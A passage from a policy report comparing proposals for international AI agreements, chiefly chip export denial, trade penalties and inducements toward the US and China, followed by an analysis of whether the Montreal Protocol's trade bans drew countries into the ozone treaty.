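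Denying China chips matters even more in a slowdown. If American companies slow down while Chinese companies can get all the chips they want, the Chinese companies will catch up, and the Americans will face pressure to speed up again. Denial makes it safer for American companies to slow down, but it also means the United States can do so and still stay ahead, so China has little reason to slow down in return.

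Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal on pacing that would keep it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. For this to work, China must believe that agreeing would end the throttling. A coalition that excludes China because of its political system can't easily make that promise.

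### Starting with the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of the MIRI group's draft. It estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next competitor would probably need a couple of years if both countries stopped. An agreement would therefore achieve very little without China, but if China joined, the members would have some time to bring in all the other countries.

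Its rules are much stricter than those in the other proposals. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, the same threshold above which Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers should need a license. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about three times as many operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval. Members would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and they would put under inspection any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

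The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body under the council would track chips from the factory onward. Article VI sets different rules for different sales:

| What a member wants to sell | To another member | To a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally allowed | Normally refused |
| Machines for making AI chips | Only if the whole council agrees | Normally refused |
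| Other advanced chips, and the machines for making them | No restriction | Only with the technical body's permission |

The measure in the last row could harm outsiders most. The draft counts a chip as advanced if it is made with a process of 28 nanometers or finer, which includes the main processors in phones and laptops. If the technical body refused permission, an outsider could lose far more than it would under Belfield's agreement. But the draft would let outsiders rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors could watch how they use it. Scher and colleagues add that if milder measures fail, members could end these rentals and stop outsiders from using members' AI models.

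If a country still seems to be working toward superintelligence, members can then impose economic sanctions and visa bans, freeze assets, and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII lets them sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centers. A single member can do this if it has credible evidence. The council reviews the action afterward, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

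These powers also apply to non-members. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An outsider that trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could, in theory, face an attack. In the other proposals, an outsider that accepts the loss of chips is free to ignore the safety rules. Under this draft, it would lose the chips and might still have to obey the main rule, so it would gain little by staying out. The threat is much less believable against an outsider with nuclear weapons, such as India or Russia, because attacking it could start a war.

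The draft is weakest against its own founders, the United States and China. Both must agree before the council can order a special inspection or find that someone has broken the rules, so each could block a case against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and act alone. If the two countries keep the agreement, it will probably be because each fears what the other would do if it collapsed, and the penalties on outsiders will have little influence on their decision.

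Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections could leak secrets, and that better training methods could make the limits on computing power useless. In their illustrative six-stage path to an agreement, chip denial begins only in the fourth stage, after joint declarations, exchanges of information and trials of the inspection methods. The "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi discussed in November 2026 would barely complete the first stage.

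MIRI sells no AI, so its authors don't have Amodei's kind of commercial stake, but they do have a strong prior commitment. MIRI's leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that the paper opens with, and a reader who thinks the book's argument is wrong will find most of these measures wildly excessive.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Founders | What members must do | What outsiders lose | How an outsider gets in |
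|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Any willing group, ideally broad | License developers and large data centers; in the strong version, also restrict trade with outsiders | Sales of AI products to members; chips and models from them | Pass an inspection of its laws and regulators |
| O'Keefe | United States and democratic allies | Regulate dangerous models, share benefits, control exports | Chips, possibly cloud computing and risky models | Accept all three commitments |
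| Belfield | United States and the allies that make chips | Meet the agency's standards and track chips | Large quantities of the most advanced chips | Pass the agency's checks |
| Amodei | Democracies | Coordinate safety rules, defend each other, reject AI-powered repression | Chips and chip-making equipment, for adversaries | Meet the coalition's standards, including the political ones |
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | Stop large training runs, restrict research, accept inspections | AI chips and chip-making equipment, possibly other advanced chips | Join and put its AI chips under inspection |

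### How the founders change the leverage

A group made up of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could start withholding chips as soon as it agreed to. But the most important outsider would be China, which is better able than anyone else to make its own chips and to retaliate. China would also be an alternative supplier for other outsiders. O'Keefe expects his agreement to compete with Chinese offers of technology with fewer conditions. A Gulf state that disliked the allies' rules could buy Chinese chips, or run Chinese open-weight models on the chips it already has.

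If China is a founder, that alternative largely disappears. With the invented numbers from the first section (B at 10, L at 100, C at 40 and q at 0.5), a country that can avoid half of its loss by turning to China stays out. If China has joined and the country can avoid only 20 percent of the loss, the left side of the rule rises from 35 to 10 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 50, which is above C, so the country joins. The members' threat would probably also be more believable, because few remaining outsiders could do the United States and China much harm in return.

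However, the United States and China do not control the supply chain by themselves. The Netherlands and South Korea control key parts of it, so the founders would need their cooperation before they could deny chips to anyone else. Yet both countries would be non-members on the first day of the MIRI agreement, and Article VI would bar the founders from selling them AI chips. The draft allows the council to add members with special leverage over AI, so the Netherlands or South Korea might cooperate in return for a seat.

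The founders would also need Taiwan's factories, but China does not recognize Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a member but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States.

The two approaches also use chips differently with China. The allies would withhold them until China accepted their rules. The MIRI draft would give China normal access to AI chips as a member, although China could buy chip-making machines only with American consent. The United States would give up its existing restrictions in return for Chinese restraint. If China fears a race, it would have a second reason to accept, because the deal would also restrain the United States.

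O'Keefe writes that if China builds an independent chip industry, the agreement he proposes would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted. So if the United States means to trade chips for Chinese membership, it will get more for them now than in ten years. But the governments furthest ahead now are also the most tempted to keep their lead instead of making the trade.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could begin while talks on a wider agreement continue. If the talks failed, the small group would still have its own agreement, and knowing this might make others more willing to compromise. This is a reasonable way to combine the two approaches, but its success depends on what the small group does in the meantime. China could still join later without giving up much if the members agree only on safety tests, though it is very hard to see how China could join if they also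 promise to defend each other against it, as Amodei's coalition might.

### Sharing chips with new members

All these proposals offer some reward for joining as well as a penalty for staying out. O'Keefe describes the rewards in the most detail and wants poorer countries to help decide what they receive. They could choose cheap access to AI models, help in adapting models to local needs, computing power to run them, training for their own experts, or cash. The countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute, but he sees no guarantee that they would be generous, since arms control agreements have often been underfunded.

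Chip-making machines carry the greatest risk if a country collects these rewards and then leaves, because a factory can keep producing new chips long after the old ones are out of date. The MIRI draft therefore lets members buy chips fairly freely but requires the whole council to approve sales of the machines. Amodei would have members share both freely. That makes his coalition more attractive to join, but a member that later changed sides could keep an entire chip industry.

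Under the MIRI draft, a country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice. Before it leaves, it must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its machines for making advanced chips. A government that has decided to build superintelligence is unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues themselves cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

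Members could instead keep some control over what they share. Belfield describes chips that need regular permission from another party and slow down or stop working without it. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China shut off each other's chips, or placing data centers in third countries, which could seize them if a member left. Access to models over the internet is easier to control, since the provider can end it at any time.

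A country whose AI can be shut off overnight depends heavily on whoever can shut it off. It might reasonably prefer slower Chinese chips that nobody can turn off, especially if it remembers the United States using its control over technology in disputes that had nothing to do with AI safety. The ability to turn chips off makes them safer for members to share, but it may also make them less valuable to the countries members want to recruit.

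## The case against penalties

Opponents of using trade penalties to recruit states disagree strongly with each other. Some want to sell China more chips, while others want to deny it chips permanently and sign no agreement.

### A rival that expects the worst

A security dilemma arises when a state takes steps to protect itself and a rival that can't tell whether those steps are defensive prepares for the worst. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, that American chip restrictions have created this problem with China. Many officials in Washington believe that the first country to build AI with roughly human abilities will gain a decisive advantage. If Chinese leaders believe it too, they will see a refusal to sell them chips as an attempt to defeat them.

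Triolo worries most about the moment when one side seems close to success. Neither government would know how far ahead the other was, and either might attack the other's data centers to be safe. China might also move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips that American developers use. An AI agreement that withheld chips from China to make AI safer could therefore make war more likely.

Triolo also thinks the restrictions make an agreement harder to reach, because safety rules can't work worldwide without China and American blacklists make it harder for Chinese AI organizations even to attend international conferences. He would begin with talks between the two governments and loosen controls on some chips, such as those for running finished models, to build trust. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) goes further and proposes that the two countries jointly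 back the world's best AI lab.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, compare AI to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Suppose holding back is worth 10 to a country if its rival also holds back and 0 if its rival races, while racing is worth 4 either way. The country should then hold back if it sees more than a 40 percent chance that its rival will. A penalty that reduces the value of racing to 2 lowers this threshold to 20 percent. But if the penalty also convinces the country that its rival is out to beat it, and its estimate of the chance falls from 50 percent to 10 percent, it will switch from holding back to racing.

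Amodei thinks a country can gain far more by racing than the rabbit a hunter gets by defecting in a stag hunt. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. If racing against a restrained rival is worth 15 and mutual restraint is worth 10, a country will race even when it fully trusts the other to hold back, so building trust is not enough. A penalty that reduced the value of racing by more than 5 would change its decision. In an earlier essay, which Triolo quotes, Amodei hoped to isolate adversaries until they were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". Triolo expects a superpower to fight back long before it reaches that point.

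Later events partly support each of them. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails in November 2026 while chip restrictions were in force, so the restrictions did not block talks as completely as Triolo predicted. But the talks have produced nothing binding, and the United States had already relaxed the restrictions somewhat by licensing the H200.

China also objects to clubs without penalties. The San Francisco declaration signed by Pax Silica partners that month contains no trade bans, but China's foreign ministry responded that countries should not form exclusive blocs. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) adds that taking part in AI governance should not be "a privilege granted by a handful of countries". A Chinese state newspaper would probably attack any American-led pact, so the article is weak evidence of what China's leaders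 would accept in private. Still, it suggests that an American-led club would win little goodwill in Beijing just by dropping its penalties.

### Selling chips to keep buyers dependent

ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is "standing firm on selling chips to China". He argues that licensed sales preserve American influence and that restrictions could give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). A company that has written its software for Nvidia's chips and trained its engineers on them will find it expensive to switch. Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, makes a similar case in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. He thinks the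 United States is building the rival it fears by pushing Chinese companies toward local suppliers.

The Trump administration applies this reasoning to most of the world. It inherited a rule that split countries into three groups, with almost no restrictions on close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before it would have taken effect, saying it would have stifled American innovation. The administration's AI Action Plan that July called for exporting American hardware, models, software and standards as a package. The administration is more cautious with China than Huang would like, and it charges a 25 percent fee on the H200 sales it permits.

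Nvidia profits from these sales and the government collects the fee, so both have reasons unrelated to AI safety to favor them. On December 3, 2026, senators questioned Huang about how many of Nvidia's advanced chips may have been diverted to China. The administration is trying to win customers for American companies, and those customers don't have to adopt any safety rules unless the seller requires it.

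A buyer's dependence gives the seller leverage only if the seller might one day stop selling, so Huang's argument supports delaying the threat more than abandoning it. Until then, the buyer has the chips and can train whatever it likes. In the joining rule from the first section, selling widely reduces s, the share of the loss that a country can avoid through substitutes. But it may also reduce q, the chance that members carry out the threat, because their companies would have more sales to lose. If s falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and q from 0.5 to 0.3, with L still at 100, the expected loss from the penalty falls only from 25 to 24.

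Supporters of denial say it is working. Anthropic calls the American controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese labs have kept close only through talent, loopholes and illicit copying from American models. Anthropic competes with those labs, so it benefits if Washington believes this. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) also treats preserving the American lead as critical. Amodei rejects spreading American AI around the world as if it were telecoms equipment, because he expects AI to reshape world politics at least as much as nuclear weapons did. Anyone who agrees with him will not want to arm a rival now in the hope of having leverage over it later.

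Dependence can also drive buyers away. According to Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), the European Union, India, Canada and Brazil have begun trying to rely less on foreign AI technology. These governments gained another reason to do so in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two newest models. Because Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality, it temporarily disabled the models for everyone, according to Yao Xu and Guo Borui's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (Fudan University, 2026).

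### Rules written by a few rich states

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to block dangerous models but objects to his plan for a coalition. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their governments were members. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, which may well be outside the coalition, and states are more likely to follow rules they helped write. Ryan points out that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and cyber defenses leave many of them badly exposed.

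*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes a related argument about restricting open-weight models. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud centers with AI chips in only 30 countries. People elsewhere must usually rent computing power abroad or run small open-weight models on ordinary machines. If rich countries restrict those models without offering an alternative, he expects users to turn to informal channels and less regulated suppliers, where nobody can check what they do. He would instead let model weights circulate widely and build safeguards into the chips that run them, under an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

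Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, warns that export controls and other policies that favor a country's own AI industry can reduce trust between nations. She finds that these policies mostly help countries that already have large technology companies and make it harder for poorer countries to develop AI suited to their own needs.

Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start a process on how to verify AI rules, with the most exposed states playing a central role in setting standards. A body broader than any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. He therefore accepts enforcement, as long as a few rich states don't control it. His favorite precedent, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, restricts nuclear exports to states that refuse safeguards, so a treaty can have both broad membership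 and a trade penalty.

Amodei stresses that members of his coalition would keep full authority over their own affairs. The coalition could also offer them practical benefits, such as common rules for approving drugs developed with AI. The best argument for starting small is that it is faster. Ryan himself notes that countries spent a decade negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that talks on AI should start early, but Amodei expects extremely powerful AI soon and could reasonably doubt that the talks would finish in time.

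Inducements would probably work best on countries with no leading AI developers. Such a country gives up little by accepting safety rules, so cheap cloud computing might be enough to win it over. Members would also avoid the resentment that a threat causes. China would give up much more and want far more in return. A generous offer also gives every country a reason to hold out for a better one.

Withholding an inducement can look like a penalty when it is something the country is used to getting. A country loses nothing when members keep it out of a computing center it never had access to. But if they refuse to sell Nvidia chips to a country that has bought them for years, that country will see the refusal as a punishment, even if the members describe continued sales as a reward for joining.

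### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, is trying to get agreement on principles first. In September 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and Brazil, in 2027. On November 30, Burnham named the proposed deal the Manchester Compact and set out four aims, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists:

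- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement contains no trade penalty. Burnham offers other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, but does not propose to tax, ban or withhold anything if they refuse to sign.

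Without a penalty, the benefits of membership alone have to outweigh the burden of the rules. British expertise is worth most to governments that can't test models themselves, and it is unlikely to persuade the United States or China to accept rules that seriously slow their developers. Both could sign the four aims as they stand without giving up much, but independent checks would burden them more if the detailed requirements were at all demanding.

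The compact might still make it easier to introduce a penalty later. If China, India and Brazil helped to write the standards, they would find it harder to call a penalty for breaking them a Western imposition. But The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham himself accepts the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act. The AI Security Institute had told him there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

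### Signing and then cheating

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think that a penalty that got China to sign would be worse than one that failed, because China would then cheat. They expect American courts to hold American companies to the agreement while the Communist Party makes sure that Chinese companies ignore it. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other countries knew about and did not punish, and to the Soviet Union's record on arms control. They also think inspections would fail because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

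They still want the United States to deny chips, cloud computing, software and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea for as long as it can, without offering them membership. They also want the government to promote American and allied industry, and Hochberg has founded several semiconductor companies. The two disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of their paper that contains the argument about inspections.

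The joining rule shows why cheating is a serious problem for penalties in particular. Suppose that a member saves C by cheating, and that if the others catch it, it loses the benefits of membership and faces the same penalty as an outsider. If v is the chance of getting caught, the member obeys the rules only if

v × [B + q(1 − s)L] > C

A penalty strong enough to make a state join can still be much too weak to make it comply. In the first section's example, the state joined because the expression in brackets was 45, which is more than C (40). It will obey only if v, the chance of getting caught, is above 40/45, or about 89 percent. If that chance is 50 percent, the expression has to exceed 80. With B at 10, L at 100 and s at 0.3, it reaches only 80 even when the penalty is certain.

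Scher and colleagues also assume that the United States and China don't trust each other, so verification is central to their draft. They would limit the size of training runs and inspect large groups of chips, which are easier to find than a phishing campaign. Dodge and Hochberg answer that computing power can't be inspected or capped either, although their policy requires the United States to keep track of chips, including those already sold. Denial does have an advantage, because American officials can enforce much of it at home and among allies, while inspections need China's permission.

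### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values or about how powerful AI will become, and no past case can settle those. Others depend on facts about how penalties have worked:

- **Recruitment:** whether past penalties brought in any state that would otherwise have stayed out. If they didn't, members would be risking a rival's hostility for little in return.
- **Staying power:** whether members keep a penalty in place when it costs their own companies sales.
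- **The target's response:** whether states under pressure retaliate or find substitutes, as Triolo and Huang expect, before they think of joining.
- **Enforcement:** whether members can stop smuggling and catch a state that signs and cheats.
- **Legality:** whether trade law allows the penalties, which also affects how many other countries will see them as legitimate.

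## Did the ozone treaty's trade bans bring countries in?

The Montreal Protocol's bans on trade with non-members probably helped to bring in South Korea, which stood to lose export markets, but China and India held out until richer countries agreed to pay. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and supporters of trade penalties often credit the bans for this, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. For example, *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023), a briefing for negotiators of a plastics treaty, presents universal membership as a result of the bans.

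### The bans and their dates

The Protocol took effect in January 1989. At first it limited five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and electronics cleaning, and three halons, used to put out fires. Article 4 set the rules for trade with non-members, and its main penalties on trade in these chemicals were phased in over three years.

| Date | What members had to stop |
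|---|---|
| January 1990 | Importing the chemicals from non-members |
| January 1993 | Exporting the chemicals to non-members |
| May 1993 | Importing certain products containing the chemicals from non-members |

The export ban was weaker in the original 1987 text. UNEP's *Article 4* shows that it bound only developing countries that had joined. Industrialized members could still export to outsiders, but from 1993 those exports counted toward their own limits. The Protocol defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Suppose a member with a limit of 100 tons made 120 and sold 20 to an outsider. Before 1993, it could subtract the 20 and meet its limit. From 1993, its consumption was 120, so it had to give up the sale or persuade its customer to join. At a 1990 meeting in London, the members agreed to extend the export ban to all members.

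The banned products included refrigerators, air conditioners, most aerosols, portable fire extinguishers and insulation boards. Members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, and dropped the idea in 1993. They promised only to "discourage" exports of the technology for making the chemicals.

Later amendments added more chemicals to the treaty. Under the current version of UNEP's *Article 4*, a country that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical. The penalty therefore also pressures existing members to accept stricter rules.

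### The exemption for outsiders that comply

Paragraph 8 of Article 4 lets members trade with a non-member if a meeting of the members agrees that it keeps to the Protocol's limits and has supplied the data to prove it. The non-member must also comply with Article 4 itself, which means it has to refuse to trade in the chemicals with other non-members.

Colombia used this exemption. The members decided in November 1992 that it was in full compliance, and UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* granted it an exemption that ran from January 1, 1993, when the export ban began, until its membership took effect.

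The exemption makes the penalty depend on what an outsider does, not on whether it has signed. A government that can't get a treaty through its parliament can still keep its trade by obeying the rules. Members lose little by allowing this, since the ozone layer benefits as much from an outsider's cuts as from a member's. The exemption also makes it harder for outsiders to complain that members are forcing them to join. A similar clause in an AI agreement might suit Taiwan, which could follow the rules even if China's objections kept it from signing. The drafters would have to change the wording, though, because paragraph 8 applies only to a "State".

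Members got much gentler treatment than non-members. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could join and then wait ten years longer than the industrialized countries to make its cuts. China's use of CFCs and halons nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, and India's nearly tripled, without either country breaking the rules. When Russia missed its limits in 1996, the other members recommended international aid to help it comply. As of 2022, they had never suspended a member. By joining, a country could therefore keep using CFCs for years without facing the trade bans on non-members.

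### Recruiting countries or keeping factories at home

The Protocol's negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of the bans. Some said the main aim was to get as many countries as possible to join. Others said it was to stop manufacturers from moving to countries outside the treaty, and that wider membership was a side effect.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, similarly distinguishes between using trade restrictions in climate agreements to stop production from shifting to countries without limits and using them to punish countries for staying out. The Protocol's import bans could prevent that shift even if they recruited nobody, because a CFC maker that moved to a non-member country could no longer sell to its old customers. Members therefore had a reason to keep the bans.

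Few companies relocated to countries outside the treaty, according to *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. This isn't strong evidence that the bans stopped them, because once nearly every country had joined, there were few non-members left to move to.

### South Korea

The best evidence that the bans recruited anyone comes from South Korea. Its factories met 36 percent of its demand for ozone-depleting chemicals in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, and according to the OECD it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of the cost of giving them up were far higher than any aid it could expect. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the Protocol threatened its access to the American and European markets. South Korea joined in 1992 and later agreed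 not to draw on the treaty's aid fund.

Much of this threat was never carried out. Electronics makers used CFCs mainly as cleaning solvents, which left no detectable trace in the finished goods. Most of South Korea's electronics would therefore have fallen under the ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Members gave up that ban the year after South Korea joined. If the country had waited, it would have learned that its biggest export industry was fairly safe.

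The OECD lists several other reasons for South Korea to join, including public concern about the ozone layer, the ten-year delay, and multinational companies' announcements that they were abandoning CFCs. It cites no South Korean government statement about which reason mattered most. The case that the trade bans brought South Korea in rests on what the country stood to lose and when it joined, so the evidence is good but only circumstantial.

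### China, India and the fund

The Protocol had contained trade bans since 1987, yet most large developing countries ignored it at first. By the London meeting, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users among them that had joined, according to DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*. She argues that the threat of losing access to the chemicals could sway only countries that couldn't make their own. China and India could make them, and if they stayed out, they could also supply other non-members. This might create a rival trading bloc that would make the bans useless.

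China could have avoided almost all of the loss from a trade penalty (s in the first section's joining rule was close to 1), so even a penalty that was sure to be imposed would have hurt it very little. South Korea could also make CFCs, but no other market could replace the United States and Europe for its electronics.

China and India had a strong bargaining position, even though India's CFC consumption in 1986 was less than 1 percent of America's. They had almost 40 percent of the world's people, most of whom did not yet own a refrigerator. By one estimate at the time, the two countries would account for a third of the world's CFC use by 2008. Both said they would join only if they got enough financial help.

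At the London meeting, the members created a fund to pay the extra costs developing countries would face in giving up the chemicals. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover China and India. China joined soon afterward and India in 1992. DeSombre concludes that the fund made universal membership possible.

She is probably right about these two countries, which had stated their conditions for joining in advance. For other developing countries, the timing is weaker evidence. Until 1993, industrialized members could still sell CFCs to outsiders, so a country that depended on imports had no urgent reason to join. Members agreed on both the fund and the wider export ban at the London meeting, so a country that joined in 1991 or 1992 might have been responding to either.

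China also felt some pressure from its customers. Its refrigerator exports fell by 58 percent between 1988 and 1991, before the treaty required members to ban refrigerators from non-members. But Chinese companies that had switched to CFC-free technology exported more. The OECD reports that this helped persuade China to give up CFCs and halons five years earlier than it had planned.

### How each new member raises the cost of staying out

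When a country joins, the market open to outsiders gets smaller, so the remaining outsiders lose more by staying out. If enough countries join, membership can reach a tipping point, after which each new member leads another country to join. The calculations by Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, described earlier, work the same way.

Suppose the founders of a treaty make up 50 percent of the world market and five outsiders make up 10 percent each. An outsider loses 1 unit for every percent of the world market that is closed to it. Its net cost of joining is the cost of following the rules minus any benefits of membership. The outsiders decide in turn whether to join.

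| Outsider | Net cost of joining | Loss from staying out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 45 | 50 | Joins |
| W | 55 | 60 | Joins |
| X | 65 | 70 | Joins |
| Y | 85 | 80 | Stays out |
| Z | 88 | 80 | Stays out |

The process stops at Y. But if the members pay 6 units to Y, its net cost falls to 79 and it joins. The members then have 90 percent of the market, which is enough for Z to join without payment. Without a trade ban, the members would have to pay all five countries their full costs, a total of 338. If the founders had only 40 percent of the market, no country would join without being paid, even with the ban.

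In this example, the ban and the payment depend on each other. The ban alone leaves out two countries, and the payment alone would be far too small. The OECD gives much the same account of the Protocol's history, in which the fund brought in China and India and the bans then made joining worthwhile for practically everyone else. By September 1997 the Protocol had 163 members. The 24 countries still outside had about 120 million people in total, and none made or used significant amounts of the chemicals.

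The trade bans could explain the surge in membership after 1990, but so could a simpler account. Only members could get money from the fund, and developing countries had years before they had to cut anything. A small country could have joined for the money without considering the bans. Countries don't need much of a threat to join a treaty that requires little of them at first. Barrett points out that nearly every country joined the United Nations climate convention, which had no trade penalties and did not require anyone to cut emissions.

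Countries were also slow to accept the Protocol's later amendments. Developing countries took almost eight years on average to ratify each of the first two, and the last country did so only in 2012. Many of the latecomers probably used so little of the newly controlled chemicals that losing the trade hardly mattered to them.

### Substitutes and the chemical industry

Another explanation is that countries joined because CFCs turned out to be easy to replace, but DeSombre says good substitutes were not ready in 1987. DuPont, the main American producer, had stopped looking for most substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when international limits looked likely. In 1988 DuPont and AT&T announced competitively priced substitutes for some uses, including electronics. Other substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, and a steep American tax on CFCs helped close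 the price gap.

Cheap substitutes therefore can't explain why governments negotiated the treaty, but they can help explain why so many countries joined in the 1990s, when following the rules cost much less than expected. This cost, C in the joining rule, was falling just as the bans and the fund were taking effect.

American chemical companies also supported the treaty. They expected strict limits at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. Some were patenting newer chemicals and hoped to sell them around the world, as *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* notes. Their support helps explain why the United States pushed for an agreement, but not why China or India would accept one.

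The companies' plans did affect other countries indirectly. Once the big manufacturers were abandoning CFCs, a country that built an export industry around them risked having no buyers. The OECD thinks the trade bans strengthened that signal. If so, the bans caused part of what looks like the effect of new technology, but it is very difficult to say how much.

### What the statistics can show

The bans applied to every outsider at once, so researchers have no unaffected countries to compare them with. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) examines a related question. Many regional trade agreements now require their signatories to control ozone-depleting chemicals or comply with the Protocol, and the study tests whether countries in such agreements ratified the Protocol's amendments sooner.

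Researchers estimated the chance that a country that had not yet ratified an amendment would do so in a given year. For the London amendment, each additional trade agreement was associated with an increase of 36 to 45 percent in that chance, and each ozone clause with a further 22 to 30 percent. For the next amendment, agreed in Copenhagen in 1992, each ozone clause was associated with an increase of 34 to 180 percent, depending on the statistical model.

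The result for trade agreements in general is fairly consistent across the models. The result for ozone clauses is clear only in the models that allow for lasting differences between countries, and in the others it could easily be due to chance. A government that is becoming more interested in both trade and the environment might sign more of these agreements and ratify amendments faster, without one causing the other.

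Lundberg and her colleagues did not test the original Protocol, because most countries had joined before trade agreements with ozone clauses became common. Their results suggest that countries with more to gain from trade accept new obligations sooner, but cannot show whether Article 4 brought those countries into the treaty.

### CFCs compared with chips

Refusing to sell CFCs to non-members cost the Montreal Protocol's members very little. American companies were selling more than $500 million worth a year in 1987, and the members were already planning to cut production. Advanced chips are a far bigger business, and the companies that make them expect it to keep growing. A country outside an AI agreement therefore has more reason to expect chipmakers to lobby against a ban on sales to non-members than a country outside the Protocol had to expect this of CFC producers.

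Most of the industry was also in countries that joined the Protocol early. In 1986 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia accounted for about 85 percent of the CFCs and halons consumed by twenty selected countries and regions listed by the OECD. China accounted for about 4 percent. In AI, China is second only to the United States, so an agreement that left it out would from the start face the rival bloc that DeSombre describes. The MIRI group's plan would have both countries as founders, which is closer to how the Protocol started.

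Chips give members one advantage that CFCs did not, because most outsiders can't make their own chips and would find lost supplies much harder to replace.

A country that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators, and in some uses the substitutes saved money. Superintelligence would have no comparable substitute, so the Montreal Protocol is a better precedent for an agreement on AI safety testing than for a halt to development.

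Paying countries to join the ozone treaty also gave them a reason to build more factories, because the ozone fund paid to close or convert them. In 1996 China asked for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The fund's committee responded by requiring countries to show that their total use was falling, and it refused to pay for plants built after mid-1995. If members of an AI agreement offered to pay outsiders to close large data centers, they would need a similar cutoff date, or some outsiders might build data centers to be paid for closing them.

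The ten-year delay for developing countries would be even harder to copy in an AI agreement. It was acceptable in the ozone treaty because those countries used small amounts of the chemicals at first and the damage built up slowly. A country that could ignore an AI agreement's limits for its first ten years as a member might build the systems the agreement was meant to prevent.

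## What the European Union's fishing warnings and bans achieved

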